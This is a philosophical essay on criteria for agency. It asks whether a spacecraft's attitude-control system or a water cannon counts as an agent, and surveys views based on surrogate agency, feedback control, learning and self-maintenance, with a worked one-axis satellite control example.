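The hospital story also tests for moral responsibility rather than agency. R2D3 isn't responsible for the killing, but a cat that steals a fish isn't responsible either, and it is still an agent. Surrogate agency, as Johnson and Powers call it, is hard to tell apart from derived agency. The two sides mostly disagree about whether derived agency is enough to make something an agent.

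### Goals that people supply

Elena Popa takes a middle view in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Popa agrees that a robot under remote control is not an agent, even if it performs some operations by itself. Other systems pursue goals under changing conditions, and Popa asks whose goals these are.

Popa's main example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. It may learn to recognise warning signs that nobody listed, and suggest a helpline in response. But people gave it the goal of encouraging users to seek help, and any goals it sets for itself are steps towards that one. Popa contrasts this with animals, which have goals such as survival and reproduction that no designer gave them.

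She concludes that AI systems depend on human goals, but not that they are mere tools. She attributes minimal agency to the more advanced ones because they do things by themselves in accordance with a goal, even though the goal is someone else's. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from much the same fact in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They say that current AI systems lack genuine agency, partly because those systems work within objectives that people programmed into them.

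Popa seems right that something can act in pursuit of a goal it did not choose. A soldier who guards a bridge under orders is acting. He has accepted the order, which no current machine does in the same sense, but that may only show that he is a more sophisticated agent.

Popa thinks the human origin of a machine's goals matters mostly for responsibility. She considers a Mars rover that has learned its own ways of getting about and falls into a hole. Although nobody taught it to go there, she argues that its designers are responsible, because they meant it to explore the planet and the fall defeats that purpose. It is therefore up to them to add better sensors or send another machine to help.

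The spacecraft probably falls short of her standard for minimal agency. She raises the question only for systems with advanced abilities, such as coping with surroundings their designers did not describe to them, and an attitude-control system relies on the star map and correction rule that engineers gave it. She also separates AI systems from simple tools because a hammer's shape is obviously connected with its use, while the workings of a learning system are so long and partly unintelligible that we need to mention its goal to explain what it does. That reason doesn't apply to attitude control, which engineers understand very well. But it would be odd if the spacecraft lost its claim to be an agent because engineers understood it.

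### Mistaking a tool for an agent

David Holtgrave thinks that ignorance is often what makes a machine look like an agent. His article *An Agent or a Tool?* (*Contemporary Aesthetics*, 2025) is mainly about art that people make using AI. He accepts that we can define agency in a way that includes AI programs, but he asks why we should when there is also a human whose agency explains the result. If a painter makes toast, we can say that the toaster toasted the bread, but we can just as well say that the painter did.

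Holtgrave imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints to order. At first the results are often wrong, but with practice she learns which commands to give and what to expect from them. Eventually she uses the robot much as she uses a brush. A visitor who sees it working complains that the robot made the picture. According to Holtgrave, the visitor says this because he doesn't know how to use the robot. If he did, he would consider the picture hers and blame any faults on how she had handled her equipment. In the same way, someone who burns her hair by drying it with a toaster should not attribute the accident to the toaster's agency.

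One objection is that nobody fully understands how AI programs work. Holtgrave answers that a photographer can learn what a camera will do without knowing the physics. Another objection is that a program may give different results for the same command. He replies that someone who throws dice intends to get a result by chance, and the dice are not a second agent.

Holtgrave draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger to explain what makes something a tool. We can list the properties of a flower, but it makes no sense to ask what it is for, as we can with a hammer. The answer for a hammer involves other things. Hammers are for driving nails, nails are for joining boards, and boards are for making walls that keep out the weather. If people printed their houses instead, the same hammer would no longer be a tool for building, so we cannot tell whether something is a tool just by studying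 its insides. Attitude control is for pointing an antenna, which is for sending measurements to Earth for scientists to study. However complicated the system is, it has a place in a chain of purposes, just as a hammer does.

This is a good reason to call the spacecraft a tool, but a tool may also be an agent, as a sheepdog is. Holtgrave recognises that a labourer on a building site can be both. He says that if the building fell down, nobody would explain the collapse by saying that the managers didn't know how to use the labourer. But he does not explain why a machine that its users understand well must differ from a dog that its shepherd understands well.

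His argument also requires a person whose actions account for the result. The water cannon always has such a person, though few people besides Tollon would have called it an agent anyway. A spacecraft may correct its attitude with nobody involved.

### Animals and infants

Infants and animals such as dogs are a problem for several of these arguments. They seem to act, but they have no language, and it is doubtful whether they have thoughts like "I shall do A". A criterion of agency that excludes them may therefore be wrong.

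Some philosophers accept the consequence, with qualifications. Keil (2021) quotes Ralf Stoecker as saying that "Strictly speaking, there is no animal action, only behaviour", although Stoecker allows that animals act in a looser sense. In her original paper, Baker similarly says that dogs and chimpanzees do things intentionally but cannot have the thoughts that full-fledged agency requires. But she worded one of her conditions for intending so that it would not exclude young children who don't yet have a concept of causing something.

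Keil observes that writers on animal minds constantly use qualifiers such as "full-blown" and "attenuated", which imply that mental abilities come in degrees. If agency also comes in degrees, a machine that is not a full-fledged agent could still be a lesser one.

Steward (2009), in *Animal Agency*, denies that choosing a definition alone can settle the matter. She cites evidence from developmental psychology that children acquire a basic concept of agency very early, before they have a developed concept of belief or desire. If so, the basic concept of an agent is not that of something that acts from beliefs and desires, which counts against treating the standard conception as simply what "agent" means. But the evidence doesn't show which things are agents, because children may apply their early concept too widely, as adults do when they see agency in moving shapes.

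The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more accommodating defence, on which the causal theory covers only intentional agency and there may be simpler kinds that do not require beliefs or desires. Berkich reports that Baker's later view also makes room for animals and infants. She came to distinguish the robust first-person perspective of persons from a rudimentary one, which is enough for minimal agency. For example, a dog that wants a bone over there digs over there, reasoning from its own position without any concept of itself.

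This defence creates a problem for those who think artefacts are only tools. If a dog can act without language or self-consciousness, the spacecraft's lack of them does not show that it can't act. Berkich thinks Baker's later view may leave room for minimal agency in machines. We can describe the spacecraft as Baker describes the dog: the Earth should be straight ahead, it is two degrees to the left, so turn left. The star tracker also measures from the craft's own position, much as the dog starts from where it is standing.

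The dog wants the bone, while the spacecraft has only a target that its operators stored in its memory. Someone could argue from this difference that only the dog acts, but they would have to explain why acting requires wanting something when a stored target can also guide behaviour.

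## Feedback control as the mark of an agent

Some engineers, biologists and philosophers think that guidance by a target is central to agency. On the simplest version of their view, a system is an agent if it uses feedback control, sensing how far it is from a goal and acting to close the gap. It does not need desires, beliefs, a language or a first-person perspective. On this view, a spacecraft's attitude-control system is one of the clearest examples of an agent.

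### One axis of attitude control

A worked example shows what feedback adds. The figures are invented for illustration, though plausible for a satellite of a few hundred kilograms. Suppose the satellite can turn about only one axis, as a door turns on its hinges, and its operators want it at an angle of zero. Many times a second, the computer calculates how hard a reaction wheel should push:

torque = −Kp × angle − Kd × rate

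Torque is turning force, measured in newton metres (N m). The angle is how far the satellite is from its target, in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees), and the rate is how fast that angle is changing. Kp and Kd, called gains, are fixed numbers that engineers choose in advance. The minus signs make the torque oppose the error. In this example, Kp is 1 N m/rad and Kd is 14 N m s/rad. The satellite's moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to turn, is 100 kg m².

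If the satellite starts at rest 5 degrees (0.087 radians) off target, the wheel at first applies a torque of 0.087 N m to turn it back, about the turning force of a nine-gram weight at the end of a metre-long arm. The rate term grows as the satellite speeds up. After about eleven seconds, with 3.2 degrees still to go, it outweighs the angle term and the wheel begins to slow the satellite. The satellite overshoots by about a quarter of a degree and settles in about a minute. Without the rate term, it would keep swinging 5 degrees to either side of the target, completing a cycle every 63 seconds.

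Feedback also deals with pushes that nobody measured in advance. If the satellite is at rest and on target when sunlight starts to exert a steady torque of 0.001 N m, the result depends on whether the controller is on. With the controller off, the satellite turns faster and faster, and after ten minutes it has turned ½ × (0.001 ÷ 100) × 600² = 1.8 radians, or about 103 degrees. With the controller on, it turns only until the angle term balances the push, which happens at 0.001 radians, or 0.057 degrees. The rule cannot remove this error, because at an angle of zero it would give no torque to resist the sunlight. The error would be acceptable for an antenna but too large for a laser range finder. Engineers commonly remove it by adding a third term, which builds up for as long as the error lasts.

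A spin-stabilised satellite instead holds its direction by spinning the whole craft like a top, which makes its axis hard to tilt. If the satellite in the example spun once a second and the same torque acted steadily across its axis, the axis would tilt by about 0.055 degrees in ten minutes, so over that time spinning would work as well as the controller. But the tilt would grow to about a third of a degree after an hour. If the torque then stopped, the axis would stay tilted, whereas the controlled satellite would return to its target. Spinning resists a disturbance without sensing anything, so it cannot correct an existing error.

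### Torpedoes, clocks and guns

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) that some machines are purposeful in themselves and that feedback guides them. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

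Rosenblueth and colleagues classify behaviour from the outside, by how an object and its surroundings affect each other. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes directly from elsewhere, as when somebody throws a ball. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A clock is not purposeful in this sense because, although somebody designed it for a purpose, its hands are not heading for any final position. People can use a gun for a purpose, but they can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to what the gun does. A target-seeking torpedo is intrinsically purposeful, and it steers by feedback, which Rosenblueth and colleagues define as control by the margin of error between the object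 and its goal.

The water cannon resembles the gun but ranks even lower in this classification, because its operator supplies all the energy in the jet, which makes its behaviour passive. Attitude control belongs with the torpedo, because the wheel's motor draws on the satellite's own power supply and the remaining error determines what the motor does. The spinning satellite is harder to place, because Rosenblueth and colleagues recognise purposeful behaviour without continuing feedback. A snake may strike at a frog so fast that no signal from the frog could alter the strike once it has begun. Similarly, engineers can point a satellite in the right direction before they spin it up, and nothing corrects it afterwards. But the satellite only goes on spinning, whereas the snake makes a movement towards something.

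Rosenblueth and colleagues modelled purpose on voluntary human movement. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water chooses the purpose without specifying how much each muscle contracts. A spacecraft's operators likewise send an angle and leave the torques to the controller. Rosenblueth and colleagues also compared badly damped machines with patients with a disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts the glass, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The satellite without a rate term would also swing more and more widely if its sensor readings reached the computer late, because each push would come too late in the swing.

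However, it is hard to judge purpose from behaviour alone. The control rule above also describes a spring with a shock absorber. The spring pulls back in proportion to the angle, and the shock absorber resists in proportion to the rate. A door with such a closer swings to its resting position from any starting angle, as the satellite does, and a steady draught holds it slightly off that position. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* treats reaching the same result from different starting points as a mark of having a goal, and contrasts this with a leaf that goes wherever the wind blows it. The door seems to pass that test, but hardly anyone thinks it has a goal.

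Rosenblueth and colleagues could answer that the door is passive, because its spring only returns the energy somebody put in by pushing it. A better answer is that the two mechanisms differ. The satellite has a sensor that measures its angle and a computer that uses the measurement, so the operators can change the target by sending a new number. Nothing in the door measures its angle, and someone who wants it to rest elsewhere has to refit the spring. Anyone who makes feedback the criterion of agency should therefore treat it as a fact about how a system works, since two systems can move in the same way even if only one of them uses feedback.

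### From purpose to agency

Rosenblueth and colleagues did not call the torpedo an agent, but later computer scientists used that word for systems that sense and act. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their artificial intelligence textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. The definition mentions neither goals nor correction. They admit that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that perceives "2 + 2 =" and chooses to display a 4, though this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. Viewing the water cannon as perceiving a push and responding with a jet would help just as little. Russell and Norvig offer the concept of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems" and do not try to divide the world into agents and everything else.

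Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, want to distinguish agents from ordinary programs. They complain that if receiving any input counts as sensing and producing any output counts as acting, every program is an agent. They also point out that nobody can act in another person's place without acting, which was the difficulty with surrogate agency. So they set out to define an agent in the basic sense, as something that acts.

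On their definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment that it senses and acts on over time. It pursues its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later, which creates a feedback loop. A payroll program takes in figures and produces payments, but it is not an agent, because the payments don't normally affect its next input and it does nothing between runs. For the same reasons, a spelling checker run on a finished document usually isn't an agent, though one that corrects words as the writer types might be.

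Attitude control meets these conditions easily. The computer reads the angle, the wheel changes it, and the next reading reflects the change. The system's goals count as "its own agenda" because Franklin and Graesser let an agenda consist of goals that another agent designed in. Their definition also excludes some cases that are awkward for the surrogate view. A fence keeps sheep in all night but senses nothing, and a landmine responds to pressure but explodes once and never senses the result, so neither is an agent, nor is the spinning satellite.

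Other consequences are stranger. Franklin and Graesser hold that a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark. By the same reasoning, a satellite that relied on a star tracker alone would stop being an agent whenever it lost sight of the stars, although a sleeping person, who senses very little, remains one. Agents can also contain other agents. The control system of a robot called Herbert consists of layers that each sense and act, and Franklin and Graesser count every layer as an agent. If each reaction wheel on a spacecraft had its own feedback loop to hold its speed, the spacecraft would contain several agents.

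People who design software still use the loop to distinguish agents from other programs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, uses it to separate agents from single calls to an AI model and from fixed scripts, which do not change their behaviour as their observations change.

### Insects, vertebrates and people

In *Why people are atypical agents* (2002), the philosopher Don Ross proposes that simple systems governed by goals and feedback, such as insects, should be the standard examples of agents. People would then be agents by extension, as countries and corporations are. He thinks philosophers who start from human action, and so tend to ask whether a machine is enough like a person to count as an agent, have chosen the wrong starting point. Part of his reason comes from economics, where an agent has consistent preferences. An insect fits that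 description all its life, but a person's preferences change, so one human being may amount to several economic agents in succession.

If Ross is right, a spacecraft's inability to think "I shall do A" matters much less, since a bee presumably can't think it either. But insects also feed, grow and reproduce, and spacecraft do not, so using insects as the standard example of agents doesn't by itself show that feedback is what makes them agents.

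Some researchers explain insect behaviour by feedback. *Living Control Systems* explains honeybee behaviour with William Powers's theory that organisms act to control what they perceive. The spacecraft does the same, in that its controller keeps the sensor reading on target. If the star tracker reads one degree too high, the craft will point one degree off while the computer calculates an error of zero.

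Insects do not always correct their mistakes, however. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance to its nest. If somebody takes the ball away, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. A female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow and leaves it outside while she checks the burrow. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, and she will repeat this dozens of times. She responds to the caterpillar's position but not to the failure of her routine. An attitude controller measures the effect of every push, so it is a better example of feedback than the beetle.

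The psychologist Michael Tomasello also bases agency on feedback, but he starts with more complicated animals. His book, as quoted in emptywheel's *free will agency and evolution* (2023), says that "feedback control organization" distinguishes agents from other beings. Tomasello's *Agency and Intentionality* (2025) explains why animals would have evolved it. No organism can inherit a ready-made response to every situation it might meet, so some organisms pursue goals, make informed decisions about how to reach them and monitor how well their behaviour is working. Spacecraft engineers face a similar problem, since they cannot list every future drift.

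In *The Evolution of Agency*, Tomasello distinguishes four types of agency in the line of descent that led to people today. He calls the oldest type goal-directed and attributes it to early vertebrates. Intentional agency came with the first mammals, rational agency with the first apes, and a shared kind with the first humans. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*), Tomasello (2025) suggests that people who want more human-like AI could learn from this history, in which each type of agency had its own architecture, more complex than the one before.

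Tomasello's advice would make little sense if artefacts could never be organised in any of these ways. But he probably does not think that every feedback loop makes an agent. OpenEvo's *Tomasello's Feedback Control Model for understanding the evolution of agency*, an outline of his theory, lists animate actors that are not agents before goal-directed ones. The spacecraft may also not fit his description, because it probably doesn't make decisions. Its control rule gives exactly one torque for any angle and rate, which leaves nothing to decide. A craft that could use either wheels or thrusters would have alternatives, but engineers might have written a fixed rule for choosing between those too.

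Other biologists accept that organisms are full of feedback but see no use for the word "agency". *Biological agency*, a paper in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, argues that feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain organisms' behaviour better than agency does. It opposes the view that no mechanism could explain agency. The argument therefore does not refute people who think that agency is a kind of feedback, but they should still be able to say what we learn about a feedback system by calling it an agent.

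### The camera and the water cannon

The water cannon is also part of a feedback loop, but its operator closes the loop. The woman and the cannon together sense, compare and correct, so perhaps the cannon is at least part of a larger system that acts.

In *Extended Control Systems*, Gentry (2020) examines when a person's control over something extends into a device. His main example is a sports photographer at a 100-metre race, who points the camera and shoots while the autofocus adjusts the lens. Gentry borrows Dennett's definition of control, on which A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. "Wants" here requires only having a goal. In this sense, the autofocus controls the lens, and the photographer controls the autofocus because he can switch it on.

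Gentry holds that a causal connection between person and device is not enough for extended control. Gentry takes this point from critics of the related idea that thinking can extend into objects. In the standard example, a man called Otto relies on a notebook to remember things, and the critics say it is a fallacy to infer from this that the notebook is part of his mind. Gentry therefore sets out three criteria for extended control. The device must process information about what it controls, the person must expect it to produce suitable results, and the person must have delegated that part of the task to it.

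Attitude control meets these criteria as well as the autofocus does. The water cannon does not, because it processes no information about where the water lands and its operator delegates none of the aiming to it. The cannon is part of her control loop only in the way that tyres are part of the loop for steering a car.

Gentry also quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan on supervisory control, in which a person gives instructions to a computer that itself closes a control loop. The Voyagers' operators have this kind of control.

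None of this shows that the camera or the spacecraft is an agent. In Gentry's example, the photographer is the agent, and the autofocus helps control what he does. A sceptic could likewise say that the spacecraft controls its attitude but only its operators act. That description fits the camera better, because the photographer is there for every picture. Voyager's operators may be asleep during a long series of corrections, and it seems implausible to count each correction as part of something they are doing at the time.

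### Thermostats

Thermostats are the usual problem case for the feedback criterion because they fully meet it. *Intelligent agents*, Roli's lecture slides adapted from Russell and Norvig's book, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots. *The Things We Do* describes even the flush toilet as a feedback device, like an ancient water clock in which Ktesibios kept the water at a constant level. In a typical toilet, a float sinks as the tank empties and opens a valve, then rises with the water and closes it.

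It would be hard to count the spacecraft as an agent but not the thermostat, because they work on the same principle, as NASA suggests by comparing them, and the one-axis controller does only slightly more arithmetic. Franklin and Graesser accept that thermostats are agents at the bottom of the scale, remarking that "Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes." Dennett accepts thermostats too, though his reasons concern prediction.

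The biologist Michael Levin defends this conclusion at more length in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*. He argues that creatures with complex goals and preferences had ancestors with simpler ones, so tracing their ancestry back far enough must lead to some minimal version. Levin suggests that simple circuits that hold a quantity steady are the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. He thinks it is misguided to ask whether such systems are really cognitive or just physics.

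Evolution shows that complex goals had precursors, but a precursor of something need not be a simple version of it. Feathers, for example, appeared before flight, and the first animals to have them could not fly at all. Similarly, a feedback loop might be part of every agent without being an agent by itself. Levin could still reply that nobody has found where in the series agency begins, and that a critic who thinks there is such a point should say what gets added there.

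*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that an agent must be able to represent the actions open to it, assess their consequences and select accordingly. It treats thermostats and single cells as agent-like only in a broad and metaphorical sense. The one-axis controller also fails this test, because its rule goes straight from a reading to a torque. The Mars rovers, which compared possible routes, come much closer to passing. The test may be too strict, though, since it is unclear whether a beetle assesses consequences.

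*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives a different reason to think that feedback is not enough for agency. Feedback explains how a system regulates its behaviour once it has an active target, but a system can do that without the further organisation that keeps its behaviour sensitive to context and in line with someone's intentions. A thermostat set to 40 degrees by mistake would keep heating the room, just as the spacecraft would hold a mistaken attitude.

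### Learning to be in control

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, proposes a requirement that would exclude thermostats without requiring beliefs or intentions. He starts from the premise that an agent must control what it does, and that the mechanism behind its behaviour must therefore be its own. He argues that a mechanism becomes an agent's own when the agent learns by trial and error. He accepts that on this view newborn babies are not yet agents.

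Räz develops the idea with a simple learning program that plays a game against an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow and then moves one place to the left or right, and the program has to move the same way to block it. At first the program has no information about what the arrows mean. Each time it blocks an attack, it receives a reward that makes it more likely to repeat the response that worked. The designers choose the learning rule, but they gradually give up control over the program's responses, and according to Räz the program acquires that control.

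A fixed attitude controller never goes through such a process. Engineers chose its gains for a satellite with an inertia of 100 kg m². If the inertia were twice as large, the satellite would overshoot by about 0.8 degrees instead of a quarter of a degree after every 5-degree error, and the controller would keep the same gains. Adding the third term, which builds up while an error lasts, would make the controller's behaviour depend on the past. But Räz says that influence from the past is necessary for learning and not sufficient for control, and here the engineers would have fixed exactly how the past affects the controller.

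Russell and Norvig also think learning matters, but they connect it with autonomy. In their sense, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on what it perceives. A Voyager probe is highly autonomous in the engineering sense but has very little autonomy in this one. Russell and Norvig still call such systems agents, whereas on Räz's view a controller that learned nothing would not be an agent.

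That seems too strict for animals. A newly hatched turtle crawls towards the sea before it has had a chance to learn, and it seems to be doing something. Räz could say that the turtle's behaviour does not yet belong to it, as he says of newborn babies, but then it would be doubtful whether Ross's insects are agents in much of what they do by instinct.

Making agency depend on how a system got its control raises a further problem. Suppose one satellite learned its gains by trial and error over its first month in orbit, and engineers then switched off the learning and copied the gains to an identical satellite. The two would respond to every later disturbance in the same way, and an engineer who inspected them would find no difference. Yet Räz would have to say that the first might be an agent and the second could not be. He could reply that ownership often depends on history, as when one of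 two identical coats is stolen. But a coat is just as warm whoever owns it, and it is not clear why history alone should decide whether a satellite can act.

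## Having goals of one's own as the mark of an agent

Räz's learning program works out its own way of blocking attacks, but its designers chose to reward it for doing so. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think a controller cannot be an agent if somebody else supplies its goal. In their view, a system acts only if it has goals of its own, as an animal does when it looks for food. They try to explain what it means to have such goals without assuming that every agent has a mind.

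### Three conditions

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde describe an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to a goal or norm, in some environment. They expect this description to be uncontroversial. For simple cases they use "goal" and "norm" interchangeably to mean a condition that a process has to achieve. They derive three conditions from the description and hold that an agent must meet all of them.

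The first is individuality. An agent must be distinct from its surroundings, and it must make the distinction itself. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every system needed an observer to mark it off in this way, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. So some things must mark themselves off, and Barandiaran and colleagues think living cells do this by continually rebuilding themselves and their membranes. (Some critics reply that even this boundary depends on a frame of reference.)

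An agent must also be the source of its activity, which Barandiaran and colleagues call interactional asymmetry. Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour active if the object supplied the energy for it, but that test gives the wrong result for a gliding bird. The wind carries the bird, which steers with slight movements, yet gliding is something the bird does. Measuring which side has more influence doesn't work either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in much the same way on the way down. What makes the dive an action is that the diver changed her situation by jumping. In simplified form, the equations for this are:

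dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of its environment. The first two equations are symmetrical, since each state changes depending on both. p stands for some of the conditions under which the two interact, such as whether the diver has rock under her feet. According to the third equation, the agent sometimes changes those conditions, which the environment typically does not. The diver uses her leg muscles to change p, and gravity then pulls her down.

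The remaining condition is normativity. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease comes from her own body, but it isn't an action because it isn't directed at anything. An agent regulates what it does by a norm it can fail to meet, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. The norm must also be the system's own, not just one by which a designer or observer judges it.

Meeting one condition for agency does not make up for failing another. A kitten kept warm by its mother is an individual, and the warmth meets a need of its own, but the mother does the warming, so the kitten is not the agent in this case.

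### How a bacterium meets the conditions

Barandiaran and colleagues' main example of a simple agent is a bacterium swimming towards food. *E. coli* drives itself along with flagella, long rotating filaments. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea describe how it alternates straight runs with random tumbles. The runs are longer where there is more food, so on average it moves towards the food. It need not know that it is going anywhere. As Barandiaran and colleagues point out, it detects only whether the concentration of a chemical is rising or falling.

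The bacterium is an individual because it uses what it takes in to rebuild its own parts, including the membrane around them. It is the source of its movement because it turns its own flagella. And it has a norm of its own because it will break down if it doesn't find food, whatever anyone thinks.

The same kind of norm could arise in something much simpler. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, describes a minimal protocell, a forerunner of living cells, that runs on three reactions:

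A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

One round of reactions turns one A and one food molecule (F) into two A's, one waste molecule (W) and one membrane molecule (M). The M molecules assemble into a membrane that holds the reactions together and limits how fast food gets in. If food enters too quickly, the protocell bursts, and if it enters too slowly, the reactions run down. So there is a right rate for food to enter, and it is right simply because the protocell depends on it.

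Fulda argues that bacteria are too adaptive to be mere machines but cannot respond to reasons in the open-ended way that cognitive agents can. If that is correct, philosophers who recognise only minds and mechanisms have left out the simplest agents.

### Attitude control

The attitude-control system comes closest to meeting the condition of being the source of its activity. Its motors turn the craft, which changes how sunlight presses on it. A satellite that tilted its panels so that sunlight turned it would resemble the gliding bird. But Barandiaran and colleagues also say that an agent must drive itself as a whole and not through an isolated module, and an attitude controller could fairly be called an isolated module. This objection is not decisive, because they admit they have not settled how to treat reflexes, which are also produced by only part of an organism.

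Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, set a stricter test, which requires an agent to initiate some of its activity from within rather than only respond to what happens to it. In the one-axis example, the control rule gives zero torque when the angle and the rate are both zero, so the wheel pushes only after a disturbance or a new command. In a brain, by contrast, a particular task typically adds only 1–2% to the background activity in the relevant areas. But Potter and Mitchell treat their criteria as matters of degree, so the satellite may meet them to a very small degree.

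It does worse on normativity, because its operators chose the target. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system is not a model of agency if it only satisfies norms from outside, for example by optimising a function that somebody else has fixed. They add in a footnote that a subsystem which regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole system, acts on that system as an external constraint. The one-axis controller is such a subsystem, because its target and gains are the same whether the battery is full or nearly empty.

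The system also fails the individuality condition. Engineers decided which parts belong to it, and nothing it does makes or replaces any of them. Barandiaran groups robots and other machines with things like rocks, which keep their structure if left alone, rather than with things that need a constant flow of matter and energy to keep theirs. A satellite can stay intact in a storeroom for years, whereas a bacterium usually falls apart once its chemistry stops.

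### When pointing keeps the power on

A spacecraft may seem to have something at stake. Many spacecraft run on sunlight, and their panels work only if they roughly face the Sun. Suppose the satellite in the one-axis example has fixed panels that start out facing the Sun, and the controller fails. The steady push of 0.001 N m turns the panels 60 degrees away in under eight minutes, which halves their power. In a little over nine minutes, they are edge-on to the Sun and produce nothing. As the satellite kept turning, panels with cells on only one side would average about a third of full power. If the craft needed more than that, its battery would run down and its computer would stop.

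The satellite's computer needs power, the power depends on pointing, and the pointing depends on the computer. Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as a network of processes in which each depends on another, supports another, and would run down without the others. The network must also adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help maintain some of those processes. Taken literally, this definition seems to include the satellite.

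Engineers commonly program spacecraft to respond to a serious fault by turning their solar panels towards the Sun, switching off non-essential systems, and waiting for instructions. In this "safe mode", the craft does what it needs to keep running, even if its operators had asked for something else. This counts against the objection that the satellite still has no norm of its own because it would obey a command to turn its panels away from the Sun.

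The spacecraft most clearly fails the condition of individuality. It helps to keep its processes going, but it neither builds nor repairs the equipment they run on. Potter and Mitchell say that organisms persist by constantly regenerating the constraints that keep them organised. In a spacecraft, these constraints are parts such as panels, wires and wheels, which channel energy into useful work. Good pointing keeps current flowing through the wires but doesn't make them, and the craft cannot replace a worn wheel bearing. Militello (2019), in *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell*, distinguishes constitutive autonomy, by which a living thing maintains itself, from interactive autonomy, by which it deals with its surroundings. The spacecraft has something like interactive autonomy but almost no constitutive autonomy.

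This affects whether the goal is really the spacecraft's. A bacterium that fails to find food ceases to exist, but a spacecraft that loses power still has its parts and may start up again when light falls on its panels. Whether losing power is a bad outcome seems to depend on what people wanted from the spacecraft. When operators switch off a satellite at the end of its mission, it is hard to say that anything has gone wrong for the satellite.

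The contrast isn't perfect, because some bacteria form spores that can lie dormant for years with hardly any chemical activity and then revive. But a revived spore goes back to building itself, which a restarted satellite never did.

It is less clear why something must build itself in order to act. Popa attributes minimal agency to systems whose goals come from people. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that a controller without a norm of its own succeeds or fails only by somebody else's standard, and so is not really attempting anything. But the target in the spacecraft's memory is a kind of standard, and the craft uses it to correct itself without supervision. The spacecraft has no stake in meeting that standard, which is a good reason to deny that it has interests but a weaker reason to deny that it acts.

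The water cannon meets none of the conditions. It does nothing to maintain its plastic tube, its operator is the source of the movement, and if the jet falls short, she is the one who has missed. On this view neither device is an agent, although the spacecraft comes much closer.

### Whole organisms and guidance from inside

Some criteria for when behaviour belongs to the thing that behaves are less demanding. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge describes a primitive agency that consists in coordinated behaviour by a whole organism. A single-celled paramecium acts in this sense when it swims by coordinating the beating of its cilia. Digestion does not count, because a subsystem carries it out. Burge's primitive agents need not have beliefs or even perceive anything.

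A spacecraft turns as a whole, but so does a leaf in the wind, so the source of the turning matters. In normal operation, one subsystem turns the spacecraft while the camera and radio operate separately. This looks more like digestion, which happens in one part of an animal, than swimming, which the whole animal does. Safe mode is closer to what Burge describes, because the craft turns, shuts down instruments and changes how it communicates as parts of a single response. The water cannon has nothing to coordinate, since it has only one moving part, which a person moves.

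But Burge was writing about organisms, and it is not obvious what counts as the whole of an artefact. Biologists have similar trouble. Militello describes *Mixotricha paradoxa*, a single-celled organism that moves using bacteria attached to its surface. If antibiotics remove the bacteria, it can no longer move. One could say either that the organism swims or that the bacteria carry it.

Babcock and McShea instead distinguish goal-directed systems from self-directed ones. A goal-directed system returns to its course after a disturbance and can find that course from different starting points. They think something larger than the system and outside it always guides it. For example, a dung beetle leaving a dung pile uses polarised light in the sky to keep to a straight path. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles got lost. Even a rock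 falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity guides it to the bottom.

Only self-directed systems, which contain both the guide and what it guides, are agents. Babcock and McShea compare a swimmer dragged out to sea by a rip current with one who swims out to get away from noisy children. Only the second moves because of her own wants, which are brain states that direct her muscles.

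The attitude-control system is goal-directed, and the stars guide it much as the sky guides the beetle. It may also be self-directed to some extent, since the computer and the wheels it directs are both inside the craft. However, Babcock and McShea picture the guide as a larger structure surrounding what it guides, and the computer doesn't surround the wheels. Still, they could not exclude the spacecraft for not being alive, since they attribute a little agency to hurricanes, because the rotating air directs the eye that forms within it. The water cannon is not even goal-directed, since a jet that a gust pushes off course does not return to it.

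Barandiaran would not go this far with hurricanes. He says a tornado disappears when the weather changes and can do nothing to save itself.

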